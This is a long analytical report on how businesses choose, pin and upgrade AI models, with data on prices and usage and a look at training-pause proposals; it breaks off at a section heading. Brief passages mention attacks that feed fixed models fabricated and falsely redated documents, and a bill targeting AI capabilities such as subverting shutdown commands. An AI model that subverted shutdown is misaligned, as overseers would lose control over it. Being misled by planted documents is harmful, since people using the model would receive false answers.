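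### New models are often not the most capable ones

Customers who adopt new models quickly often seem to want something cheaper than the frontier models. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, publishes an index of the models its customers use. *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of another French article, gives some of the index's figures. Between late September and early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 7.2% to 38% of the tokens that customers used on proprietary models. Over the same period, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6%, although it had the best score on Databricks' own coding test.

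| Model | Coding tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | $1.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | $0.05 |

Customers were moving quickly to a new model, even though a more capable one was available and another with the same test score was cheaper. Price and test results therefore don't fully explain the choice.

Elsewhere, cheap models handle an even larger share of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Tunguz calculates in *Model Release Exhaustion* that about 84% of tokens among OpenRouter's leading models went to models below the state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens had about 77% of the frontier's measured performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable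 5.

A business that gains from cheaper models still has some upgrade dependence, because its profits would be lower without them.

Measuring use by spending gives expensive models more weight than counting tokens does. According to Vercel, the four leading American developers took 95% of spending on its gateway in June 2026. Anthropic took 61%, with 32% of the tokens. Its share was at least 72% for coding agents, back-office agents and app generation. These companies also sell cheap models, so not all of that money went to frontier models.

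## Which kinds of work call for the newest models

How much a business gains from a more capable model depends partly on the kind of work. Demirer and colleagues tested this for 2025 by giving each model a capability score and working out the scores of the models customers were buying.

### How far most use trails the best model

Demirer and colleagues collected token counts from OpenRouter's website. OpenRouter also classifies a random sample of requests by type of work. Its customers are mainly app developers, often at young companies, so Demirer and colleagues added Microsoft's records of companies' model use on Azure to cover more established firms. Those records run from July 2023 to June 2025, when OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure.

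The capability score, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines eight tests covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, difficult academic questions, two kinds of programming, competition mathematics, following instructions and reasoning over long documents. GPT-4 scores 0.24. Only about half of OpenRouter's models had a score, but those models handled 87% of the tokens.

In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but only about a tenth of tokens came from models scoring above 0.6, and half came from models scoring 0.44 or below. Azure's customers also mostly used models well short of the best available.

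The strength of the models people used varied widely by type of work. In the 30 days to 6 December, the models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. People also used much weaker models for role-play. Programmers used models closest to the frontier, but even they often chose something cheaper. The most popular programming model that autumn was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, low-priced model that the coding app Roo Code offered free.

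The index includes two programming tests but no translation test, so a model that scores 0.32 may translate as well as one that scores 0.7. If so, translators would have little reason to pay for the higher-scoring model.

Prices varied even more than scores. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimization (helping web pages rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. A low price doesn't reliably indicate that a customer is using an old model, since legal users were among the quickest to adopt new ones. Trivia and marketing users had not moved to the latest version of their favorite model.

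### Most users trail the frontier but move up with it

The same data show rapid upgrading. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had not yet been released in February. They handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in September and about 60% in December. The median score rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year.

Even January's median score was higher than that of GPT-4, the world's best model until about April 2024. The typical token therefore came from a model less than a year behind the frontier.

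Falling prices explain how customers could keep moving to more capable models without paying more. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4's level of capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. If customers had wanted only the capability they already had, the average price they paid should have fallen steeply. Instead it stayed near $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, and output prices moved between about $2 and $4.

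Suppose a company pays $1 per million tokens for a model that scores 0.30. A year later, it can get the same score for 10 cents, or a score of 0.44 for $1. Even the model that scores 0.44 is far behind the best one.

Demirer and colleagues published a revised version, without Peng or the Azure data, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It repeats the rise from 0.30 to 0.44 and describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", in a passage that asator reprinted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

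Some of the rise in the median probably came from growth in programming. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Programmers use more capable models than most customers, so this growth would have raised the median even if nobody had replaced a model. As a rough estimate, if programming had always used models averaging 0.51 and all other work had used models averaging 0.37, the overall average would have risen from about 0.385 to 0.44, an increase equal to around 40% of the rise in the median.

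The rest would have to come from people using better models for the same kinds of work. For example, the Azure records show that the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell immediately and steeply when GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

### A cheap model is often a new one

A business that avoids frontier prices can still depend on new releases. In 2025, developers of closed models rarely changed a model's price after launch. Demirer and colleagues recorded these prices weekly, and less than 1% of them, weighted by use, had changed. A customer who stayed on an old closed model usually kept paying its original price, and had to switch to a newer model to benefit from the general fall in prices.

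That has changed somewhat. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reports that average token costs fell sharply after mid-May 2026 because leading developers cut prices to win back customers. But many of the cheapest options are still recently trained models. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, compares models on its own programming test. These are some of its results from November 2026:

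| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 63.7% | $6.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.5% | $10.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.0% | $2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.8% | $1.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 37.5% | $0.31 |

Haiku 5.5 gets about two-thirds of Fable 5.2's score for 3% of the cost. A business that picks it over Fable saves money but still benefits from upgrades. If Anthropic had stopped training small models after its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, that business would have missed an upgrade, even though it never buys frontier models. It may also depend on frontier models indirectly, because vendors often train small models to imitate large ones.

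Users of cheap open-weight models also switch models over time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a year of traffic in which DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months. Their shares then fell as Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2, and less popular models gained share.

The journal article, again as quoted by asator, gives three reasons for falling prices. Better designs and training methods get the same capability from a smaller model, better hardware and software make each model cheaper to run, and vendors compete. Only the first requires training new models, so prices could keep falling without them, though probably more slowly.

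### Sending routine work to cheaper models

Some businesses use a router, software that sends each request to the model best suited to it, such as a small model for a simple question or a frontier model for a complicated one. ByteByteGo's *How Smart Model Routing Can Cut LLM Costs by 10X* (2026) gives sorting support tickets into billing, technical and account-related as an example of work that doesn't need the most capable model.

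In mid-2025 few companies divided their work this way. Just over half of Azure's customers used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues concluded that most firms with several models were experimenting. By 2026 routing had become a large business. Mills reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion, and that Meta was reportedly building a rival service that could lower its own AI costs.

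The most detailed recent figures on prices come from Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, who tracked OpenRouter daily from early August to mid-September. The results depend heavily on whether the models are sorted by their price for input tokens or for output tokens:

| Price per million tokens | Share of tokens, by input price | Share of tokens, by output price |
|---|---|---|
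| Under $1 | 80% | 57% |
| $1 to $5 | about 17% | about 33% |
| $5 or more | 3.3% | 10.5% |

After adjusting for one model's price cuts, expensive models kept their existing volume but got almost none of the growth. The share of tokens going to models with input prices of $5 or more fell from 6.1% to 2.4%, and their volume dropped by 34%. Selland at first thought that customers were abandoning these models, but one vendor had cut a popular model's price from $5 to $2.50 and then $2, which moved it out of the group. Without those cuts, the group's volume would have risen by 2%. Its share would still have fallen to about 3.7%, because total volume grew by 68%.

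According to *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026), OpenRouter accounts for only about 2% of the tokens used worldwide each month, so large companies that buy directly from a developer may behave differently from its users. Selland points out that usage data show what customers chose, which may differ from what they needed. A company may pay for an expensive model because nobody has tested a cheaper one.

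In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) tested cheaper models on a benchmark of banking tasks, adapting the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one setup, sending difficult situations to a larger model. This matched a frontier model at 7% of the cost of running it. That figure leaves out developers' time, and the method works only if there is a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. It could also make later migrations more expensive, since a business with separate instructions for three models has three sets to retest.

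Routing can also divide a single job between models. An AI agent works in many small steps, and at each step the software sends the model its instructions and the whole history so far. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites an estimate that this input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session. Mane recommends keeping frontier models for the steps that need judgment and using cheaper models for the rest.

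A business that uses frontier models only for the hard steps of a job may depend on them much more than its token counts suggest, because those steps may determine whether the whole job succeeds.

### Why coding is the strongest case for upgrading

On OpenRouter, the most popular model for programming went from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, then to Claude 4 and Claude 4.5, each time right after the new model's release. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming. But demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls it surprising that old models often keep users on a platform where switching is so easy.

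Users also choose more capable models for coding from those available at any one time, although the difference is modest. The Decoder reports that paying users of Anthropic's Claude app chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of coding tasks and 45% of educational ones. According to Anthropic (2026), API customers' choice of model varied with the task about twice as much.

Companies that sell coding tools have more reason to upgrade than most of their customers, because programmers can easily switch to a rival with a better model. Cursor lets its customers choose between vendors and has also trained its own model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's test, just behind Claude Opus 4.7's 64.8%. On a separate index of coding tasks, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus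 4.7 at its highest setting. A pause on training could stop Cursor from improving its own model and from adopting new ones from other companies.

#### What programmers do with a better model

The programmer Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. Cursor's customers seem to have had a similar experience. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included both releases. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about simple work grew by 22% and those about complex work by 68%, though developers took four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks.

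Cursor ran the study with Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, and has an interest in showing that better models increase demand. The figures compare use before and after, so they also include the effects of practice and changes to Cursor itself.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to isolating the effect of the model. In a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then looked separately at people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gain in commits (saved changes to code) shrank and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released.

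If practice were the main cause, the gain should have grown gradually. Developers who adopted an earlier tool with an unchanging underlying model in 2022 showed no later rise. This is probably the best direct evidence that existing users benefit from a new model. But the data end on 22 December 2025, only about a month after Opus 4.5 was released, and changes to Claude Code's software could have contributed to the gain.

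#### How much reaches the final product

Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Amount compared with before AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
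| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

They also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Their explanation is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They model each stage as combining the output of the stage before with further effort. If the earlier output grows without limit while that effort stays fixed, the stage's own output can grow at most by a factor of

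(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily the earlier output can replace effort at this stage. They estimate it at 0.25, so not very easily. θ measures how much the stage's output responds to more input from the previous stage. If 1% more code led to 0.5% more finished changes, θ would be 0.5, and the limit would be 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even an unlimited supply of code would then increase finished changes by only 26%.

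A new model that only writes code faster may therefore add little to a software company's final output. One that can also review code or test a release could add much more, because it would remove part of the human bottleneck. There are signs of this in 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents create commits without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, around when Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. Those developers may have had good reason to trust the new models, or they may have become less careful.

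The study is less informative about businesses' internal software, most of which it leaves out. For example, a company might use AI to improve its own accounting system without publishing a release. The benefits of better models are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since the most active tenth of Cursor's users consume nearly two-thirds of its tokens.

### Support tickets and documents

A system that sorts support tickets has much less to gain from a better model. Suppose a firm receives 100,000 tickets a month, its pinned model sorts 97% of them correctly, and each mistake costs $2 of staff time. The errors cost $6,000 a month, which is the most that even a perfect model could save unless it was also cheaper to run. If migration cost $60,000, as in the earlier example, the firm would need ten months to recover the money at that rate.

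Extracting names, dates and totals from invoices is similar, because each item has a definite right answer and the current model may already get nearly all of them right. Verint chose a small open-weight model to answer questions from documents, which also fits this pattern.

To find out which model such a system needs, Selland proposes running real work through the whole range of models and choosing the cheapest that meets a standard set in advance. If that model is old, the business doesn't currently need an upgrade for that task. If it is new, the business benefits from new releases even though it has no use for frontier models.

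The limit on savings applies only to the task as the firm now defines it. If the firm also wanted a model to investigate complaints and issue refunds, it might need a better one for that job.

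## Could today's models go on serving businesses for years?

A pinned model's weights don't change, so it would sort a firm's support tickets as well in 2029 as it does now if the tickets stayed the same. But the firm will launch products missing from the model's training data, its suppliers will change their software, and governments will pass new laws. Whether today's models would stay valuable depends on how far vendors and customers can make up for these changes without a new frontier model, and on whether vendors would keep the models running at a price customers accept.

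### Facts after the cutoff date

A model learns from training text that ends at a cutoff date. For later information, it needs a search tool or documents that the customer sends with the request. Many business applications already work this way. The dental practice's phone line reads its opening hours from its instructions, and Verint's product answers from documents, so the cutoff hardly matters for either.

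It matters more for an assistant that follows markets or the news. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, put 144 questions about fast-changing facts to 13 models, once from memory and once with web search. These are six of the results:

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
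| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Search helped every model, but it helped better models more. Qwen3.8-27B and the older Qwen3-32B knew similarly little from memory, yet search raised the newer model's score by 24 points and the older one's by 13. Search therefore makes up for less of the missing knowledge when a customer uses a weak model, though during a pause the customer could still switch to any better model that already existed.

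The two best models erred mainly when they had found the right page but conflicting pages misled them. In a controlled test, GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when it received only the right documents. Outdated pages lowered that to 64.6%, and a mixture of outdated pages and similar pages that didn't fit the question (such as figures for the United States instead of the world) lowered it to 55.6%. Increasing the number of outdated pages made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring for businesses that keep using a model while old pages pile up.

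These scores understate how well the models would do in everyday use, because many of the questions came from a set whose makers had rewritten them until frontier models kept failing. GPT-5.4 with search got 85.7% of the easiest group of questions right. But the study covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show how one model fares over several years.

### New software and new laws

Programmers' tools change constantly, and a coding model tends to write for the versions in its training data. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, and asked 11 models to write code that used them. Given only a short description of a change, the models used it about 75% of the time, and 42.55% of the code that used it would run. Full documentation raised that share to 66.36%. Telling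 the models to reason first and then check their own work added about 11%.

Reverting to old functions explains only part of the failures. It accounted for 16.4% of the cases where a model didn't adopt a change. Much of the code that failed to run had other faults, such as wrong parameters, which a more capable model might have avoided even with the same cutoff date. The models were also small or old (GPT-4o mini was one), and unlike current coding agents, they couldn't run their code and read the error message. So today's best models would probably do much better, at least with documented changes.

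New laws pose a similar problem. A new tax rate is easy to handle because the customer can put it in the instructions or in ordinary code. An AI legal assistant has a harder task because a repealed statute stays online beside its replacement, and a newer rule may apply only in another country. Tests by Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can often discard the repealed statute if it has a date, but may well use the foreign rule by mistake. Customers can reduce the risk by giving the model a checked collection of current law instead of access to the open web.

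### Newly found security weaknesses

A model's training data can't include security holes found in software libraries after training ends. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which models recommended outdated functions even where safer ones existed, mainly because their training data was old. Conventional scanning software can catch many known holes before the code goes into use, and its makers can update it without changing the model.

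Attackers may also target the model itself, and they can study one that never changes for as long as they like. Vendors can respond with filters, but tests with fabricated and falsely redated documents show that how well this works depends on the model doing the filtering. When GPT-5.4 mini could see each document's web address, screening the documents first raised its score from 43.1% to 57.6%. Without the addresses, screening raised it from 34.0% to 43.1%. For GLM-4.7-Flash, screening lowered the score from 34.8% to 19.8%. Neither model got back to the score it had with only the right documents, so a business that lets a fixed model read the open web would have to accept some risk or have a person oversee it.

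### Compatibility

A pinned model can also become unusable when the services around it change. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects temperature and two related settings for every model, including old ones. An application that stays on an earlier version of the API can still use those settings with older models. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and Agent Builder to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move the prompts into their own code.

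Programmers can update the request or write a small adapter, and a vendor that buys new chips can rewrite the software that runs the model on them. None of this requires training the model again, but the work recurs for every model the vendor keeps.

### Maintenance or upgrade?

A maintenance update restores performance that a model has lost because the world changed. A capability upgrade makes a model better at tasks that haven't changed, such as an olympiad problem from 2020. A pause on upgrades alone would require a way to distinguish them from maintenance, and definitions of training don't separate the two well. The table compares a strict rule, which bans all training, with a loose rule, which bans only training runs above a computing limit.

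| Change | Purpose | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add search or current documents | Maintenance | Allows | Allows |
| Write new filter rules by hand | Maintenance | Allows | Allows |
| Retrain a small screening model | Maintenance | Stops | Allows |
| Train an existing model on recent text | Mostly maintenance | Stops | Allows if the run is small |
| Repair a weakness in the weights | Maintenance | Stops | Allows if the run is small |
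| Build better software around a model | Upgrade | Allows | Allows |
| Use reinforcement learning to teach harder tasks | Upgrade | Stops | Allows up to the limit |
| Train a new frontier model | Upgrade | Stops | Stops |

Under the strict rule, businesses would lose some repairs but could still get more out of existing models through better tools and routing. The loose rule would keep those repairs but also allow some upgrades.

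Regulators could instead judge an update by its results, approving it only if the model's scores on fixed tests rose by no more than a small margin. Such a rule would need reliable measurements of small gains. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability and checked nine of the ten that anchored the scale. Six showed signs that test questions may have leaked into training data. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but it considerably changed the distances between them, which regulators would need to measure to apply the rule.

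Even a pure maintenance update would produce a new snapshot, so careful customers would have to test it like any other.

### Would vendors keep old versions longer?

Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with the number on offer, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). That number can rise quickly, as the company's list of Claude models shows. At the start of December 2026 the list had 16 active models, 15 of them released that year, and Anthropic had retired eight since January.

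During a pause, the company's list of models would stop growing once it had released the ones it had already finished, so its stated reason for retiring models would mostly no longer apply. OpenAI also links its retirements to the launch of newer models, though it doesn't mention capacity.

Vendors would still have other reasons to retire old models. Each model needs spare machines for busy periods and engineers who remember how its software works. If this cost an average of $50 million a year per model, which is only a guess, keeping all 16 would cost $800 million a year, a little over 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The company could afford that. But if demand kept growing and chips were scarce, the vendor could earn more by using a little-used model's reserved machines to run a popular one, and would be tempted to retire the old model.

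Longer service would save substantial money for customers who don't want to switch models. Verint has had to migrate roughly every 12 months. At that pace, a firm that paid $60,000 per migration would save up to $180,000 if vendors retired no models for three years.

### Keeping a version after retirement

Dedicated capacity is one option today for a customer who needs a particular version, and OpenAI may sell it in some cases after a shutdown. The customer normally pays for the machines whether they are busy or idle. If this cost $25,000 a month, it would be reasonable for the customer-service firm whose model brings in $400,000 a month, but far too expensive for the dental practice.

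Vendors sometimes make exceptions. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and in the API for approved applicants. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promises to grant API requests liberally but makes no similar promise for other models. Opus 3 was also an unusual choice, because Anthropic picked it partly for its character, which many people were fond of.

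Storing a model is far cheaper than serving it. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. Stored weights don't help a customer whose application has stopped working, but they mean a retired model could be brought back. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz points out that the promise would lapse if the company closed, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

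A downloaded open-weight model gives a customer the most control, but few American businesses seem to use one. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6% of businesses on the corporate spending platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. That is far below the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's gateway, whose customers are developers. Ramp's figure probably leaves out businesses that run a free model on machines they already rent.

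### Prices without new models

A freeze on training would remove the main source of falling prices. Zhu tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of the same model fell by about 7% a year, while prices adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year. The whole difference came from the arrival of more capable models. If those rates continued, a firm spending $100,000 a year would pay about $81,000 for the same work after three years if it stayed on its model, and about $22,000 if it moved to new models of equal capability.

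The estimate of a 40% fall is uncertain (the 95% interval is about 10% to 59%), and most of the fall came in 2025. The adjusted index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also used list prices, which don't include discounts to large customers.

The faster fall that Gundlach and colleagues found, five- to tenfold a year, is in the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 1.3, which leaves roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for competition. "Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token, all of which normally require training a new model. It may also include better serving software, which the estimate doesn't separate out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that the estimate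 rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for one of the benchmarks.

Hardware alone would still cut costs by about 23% a year if the factor of 1.3 held. Competition could cut prices further, but only until profit margins ran out.

The 7% may also understate the price cuts that would happen in a pause. Vendors now compete largely by releasing new models, so they have little reason to discount old ones. Where many companies host the same model, they compete on price instead. Demirer and colleagues found that open models changed price, mostly downwards, in 5.5% of the weekly observations for each host, compared with 1.8% for closed models. Closed vendors can also cut the price of an existing model sharply, as OpenAI did with its 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna.

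Customers can also save by switching to simpler models. Roytburg reports that the price American businesses on Ramp paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September, partly because they made this switch. Customers could still do this during a pause, but those already using the cheapest adequate model couldn't save any more this way.

### Could vendors pay for the service?

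Anthropic's finances suggest that selling access to models can cover its costs. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the company's first operating profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and $131 billion in cash on hand. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so the company may not have made an ordinary operating profit that quarter. Its operating costs include developing new models, and part of that work would stop in a pause.

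Anthropic's spending commitments are much harder to cover. Published totals differ, probably because they count different contracts. The headline of Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) mentions $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion for computing alone. Spread evenly over ten years, $800 billion would be $80 billion a year, more than the $67 billion Anthropic would earn annually at its third-quarter rate. Williams concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

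Business spending on AI might still grow a good deal without new models, because many businesses have barely begun to use the existing ones. But vendors would lose their best opportunity to charge more. On Ramp, the average price customers paid rose after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell back each time.

A pause covering every vendor would hurt each of them less than falling behind alone would. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared less well with rivals' in practice. If nobody could release a better model, the leaders would keep their position for longer. But they would face more price competition if the rules let weaker vendors catch up, which would help customers and make the commitments harder to meet.

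A vendor that couldn't meet its commitments would probably renegotiate them before it switched off a profitable service. Even in bankruptcy, creditors would have good reason to keep running any model that earned more than it cost to serve. They would have less reason to keep a little-used snapshot, so customers pinned to unpopular versions would be most at risk. Companies that host models on borrowed money could fail sooner. Roytburg cites a Morgan Stanley warning that up to $300 billion of bonds for new data centers could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

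## Does pinning support a pause on training alone?

Someone who wants to stop the training of more powerful AI models could use pinning to answer the objection that businesses can't do without new ones:

1. If AI models stopped working tomorrow, businesses would immediately lose the work that models already in service do for them.
2. A training-only pause leaves those models in service.
3. Most businesses already go a long time between upgrades.
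4. A training-only pause would therefore cost customers little, and they would resist it less than a shutdown.

The argument works even if customers stay on old versions only because switching is a nuisance. A firm that would have skipped the next three releases loses nothing when those releases don't arrive.

The conclusion is that a pause would harm customers little, and less than a shutdown would. The second claim is much safer, because almost any business that uses AI would rather keep today's models without improvements than lose them all. The first depends on how long the pause lasts, what it covers and what the business sells.

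### What pause proposals would do to existing models

Campaigners have said from the start that customers could keep what they have. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the letter did not seek to stop the use of systems already on the market. People worried about AI risk debated a pause later that year and agreed on little, but Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports some agreement that governments would ban only frontier models, while smaller models and new uses would either be allowed or go through a regulator. PauseAI, a volunteer campaign, says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal, although it also wants an international agency to approve deployments (PauseAI, 2024).

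The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes closest to the full argument. It would allow the use of existing models to balance costs and benefits. The institute and the other campaigners argue mainly from safety and political practicality, so evidence that businesses upgrade late would add to their case.

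Two American bills from 2026 would restrict AI in different ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt data center construction. The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for six months | Unaffected |
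| PauseAI, 2024 | Training general models more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety | Almost all stay legal |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Safe uses continue, with large groups of chips under monitoring |
| Data center bill, 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centers | No direct limit |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and, until a new agency sets rules, advanced development | No stated exemption |

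The data center bill would leave every model running but could still hurt customers. If demand kept growing while the supply of computing didn't, vendors would have to raise prices or ration access.

The Sanders–Casar bill could also affect existing models directly. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A strict regulator might apply that definition to GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removing one from a model in service would mean changing its weights or the filters around it, so even a pinned application might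 behave differently. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Even the draft treaty allows existing models to run freely only as long as no one has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI development. Once someone has, its drafters warned in November 2025, governments must control use as well as training. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By the drafters'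 reasoning, a pause on training alone may therefore already be too weak for the strongest models. Customers pinned to older and weaker models would have the least to fear from controls on use.

It also matters whether "existing" models include those that are trained but not yet on sale. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, and the newest is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. If a pause began now and allowed their release, customers could get at least one more large upgrade.

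Some limits would hardly interrupt upgrades. The same report quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, saying the company trained most of its 2026 releases with less than 10²⁶ operations. A 2025 Senate bill applies only above that figure, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. This measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under a limit on loss alone, vendors could keep improving their models with reinforcement learning and selling the results.

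### How long customers have gone without an upgrade

Most of the general-purpose versions that OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn lasted one to two and a half years. A six-month pause is much shorter than the gaps between upgrades that customers already accept. There is no comparable evidence for a five-year pause, because vendors withdraw hosted models long before they are five years old.

Customers also choose to stay behind the newest model and can upgrade whenever they like. A firm that has stayed on GPT-4o for two years could have moved to a better model whenever its work changed or a competitor pulled ahead. During a pause, it could upgrade only as far as the last release.

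The year after the 2023 letter is a rough test of a pause, even though nobody paused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, and by Demirer and colleagues' capability scores it remained the best model until about April 2024. Customers therefore went a year without a more capable model, twice as long as the pause the letter had proposed. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, businesses on Azure immediately left the most popular older models. They had coped with the gap, but many evidently wanted something better or cheaper, and GPT-4o was both faster and cheaper than GPT-4.

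If developers had stopped training for six months in 2023, GPT-4o might have arrived in November 2024 instead of May. Customers would have noticed little during the pause, but they would later have waited six extra months for an upgrade they wanted.

Proposed pauses have also become longer since 2023. The treaty's drafters think a halt may have to last decades, and say that five years might not be enough. A 2025 statement with more than 50,000 signatures, quoted in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. PauseAI also sets no end date. Evidence from pinning is therefore most relevant to short pauses, which campaigners no longer ask for.

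### Improvements still available from existing models

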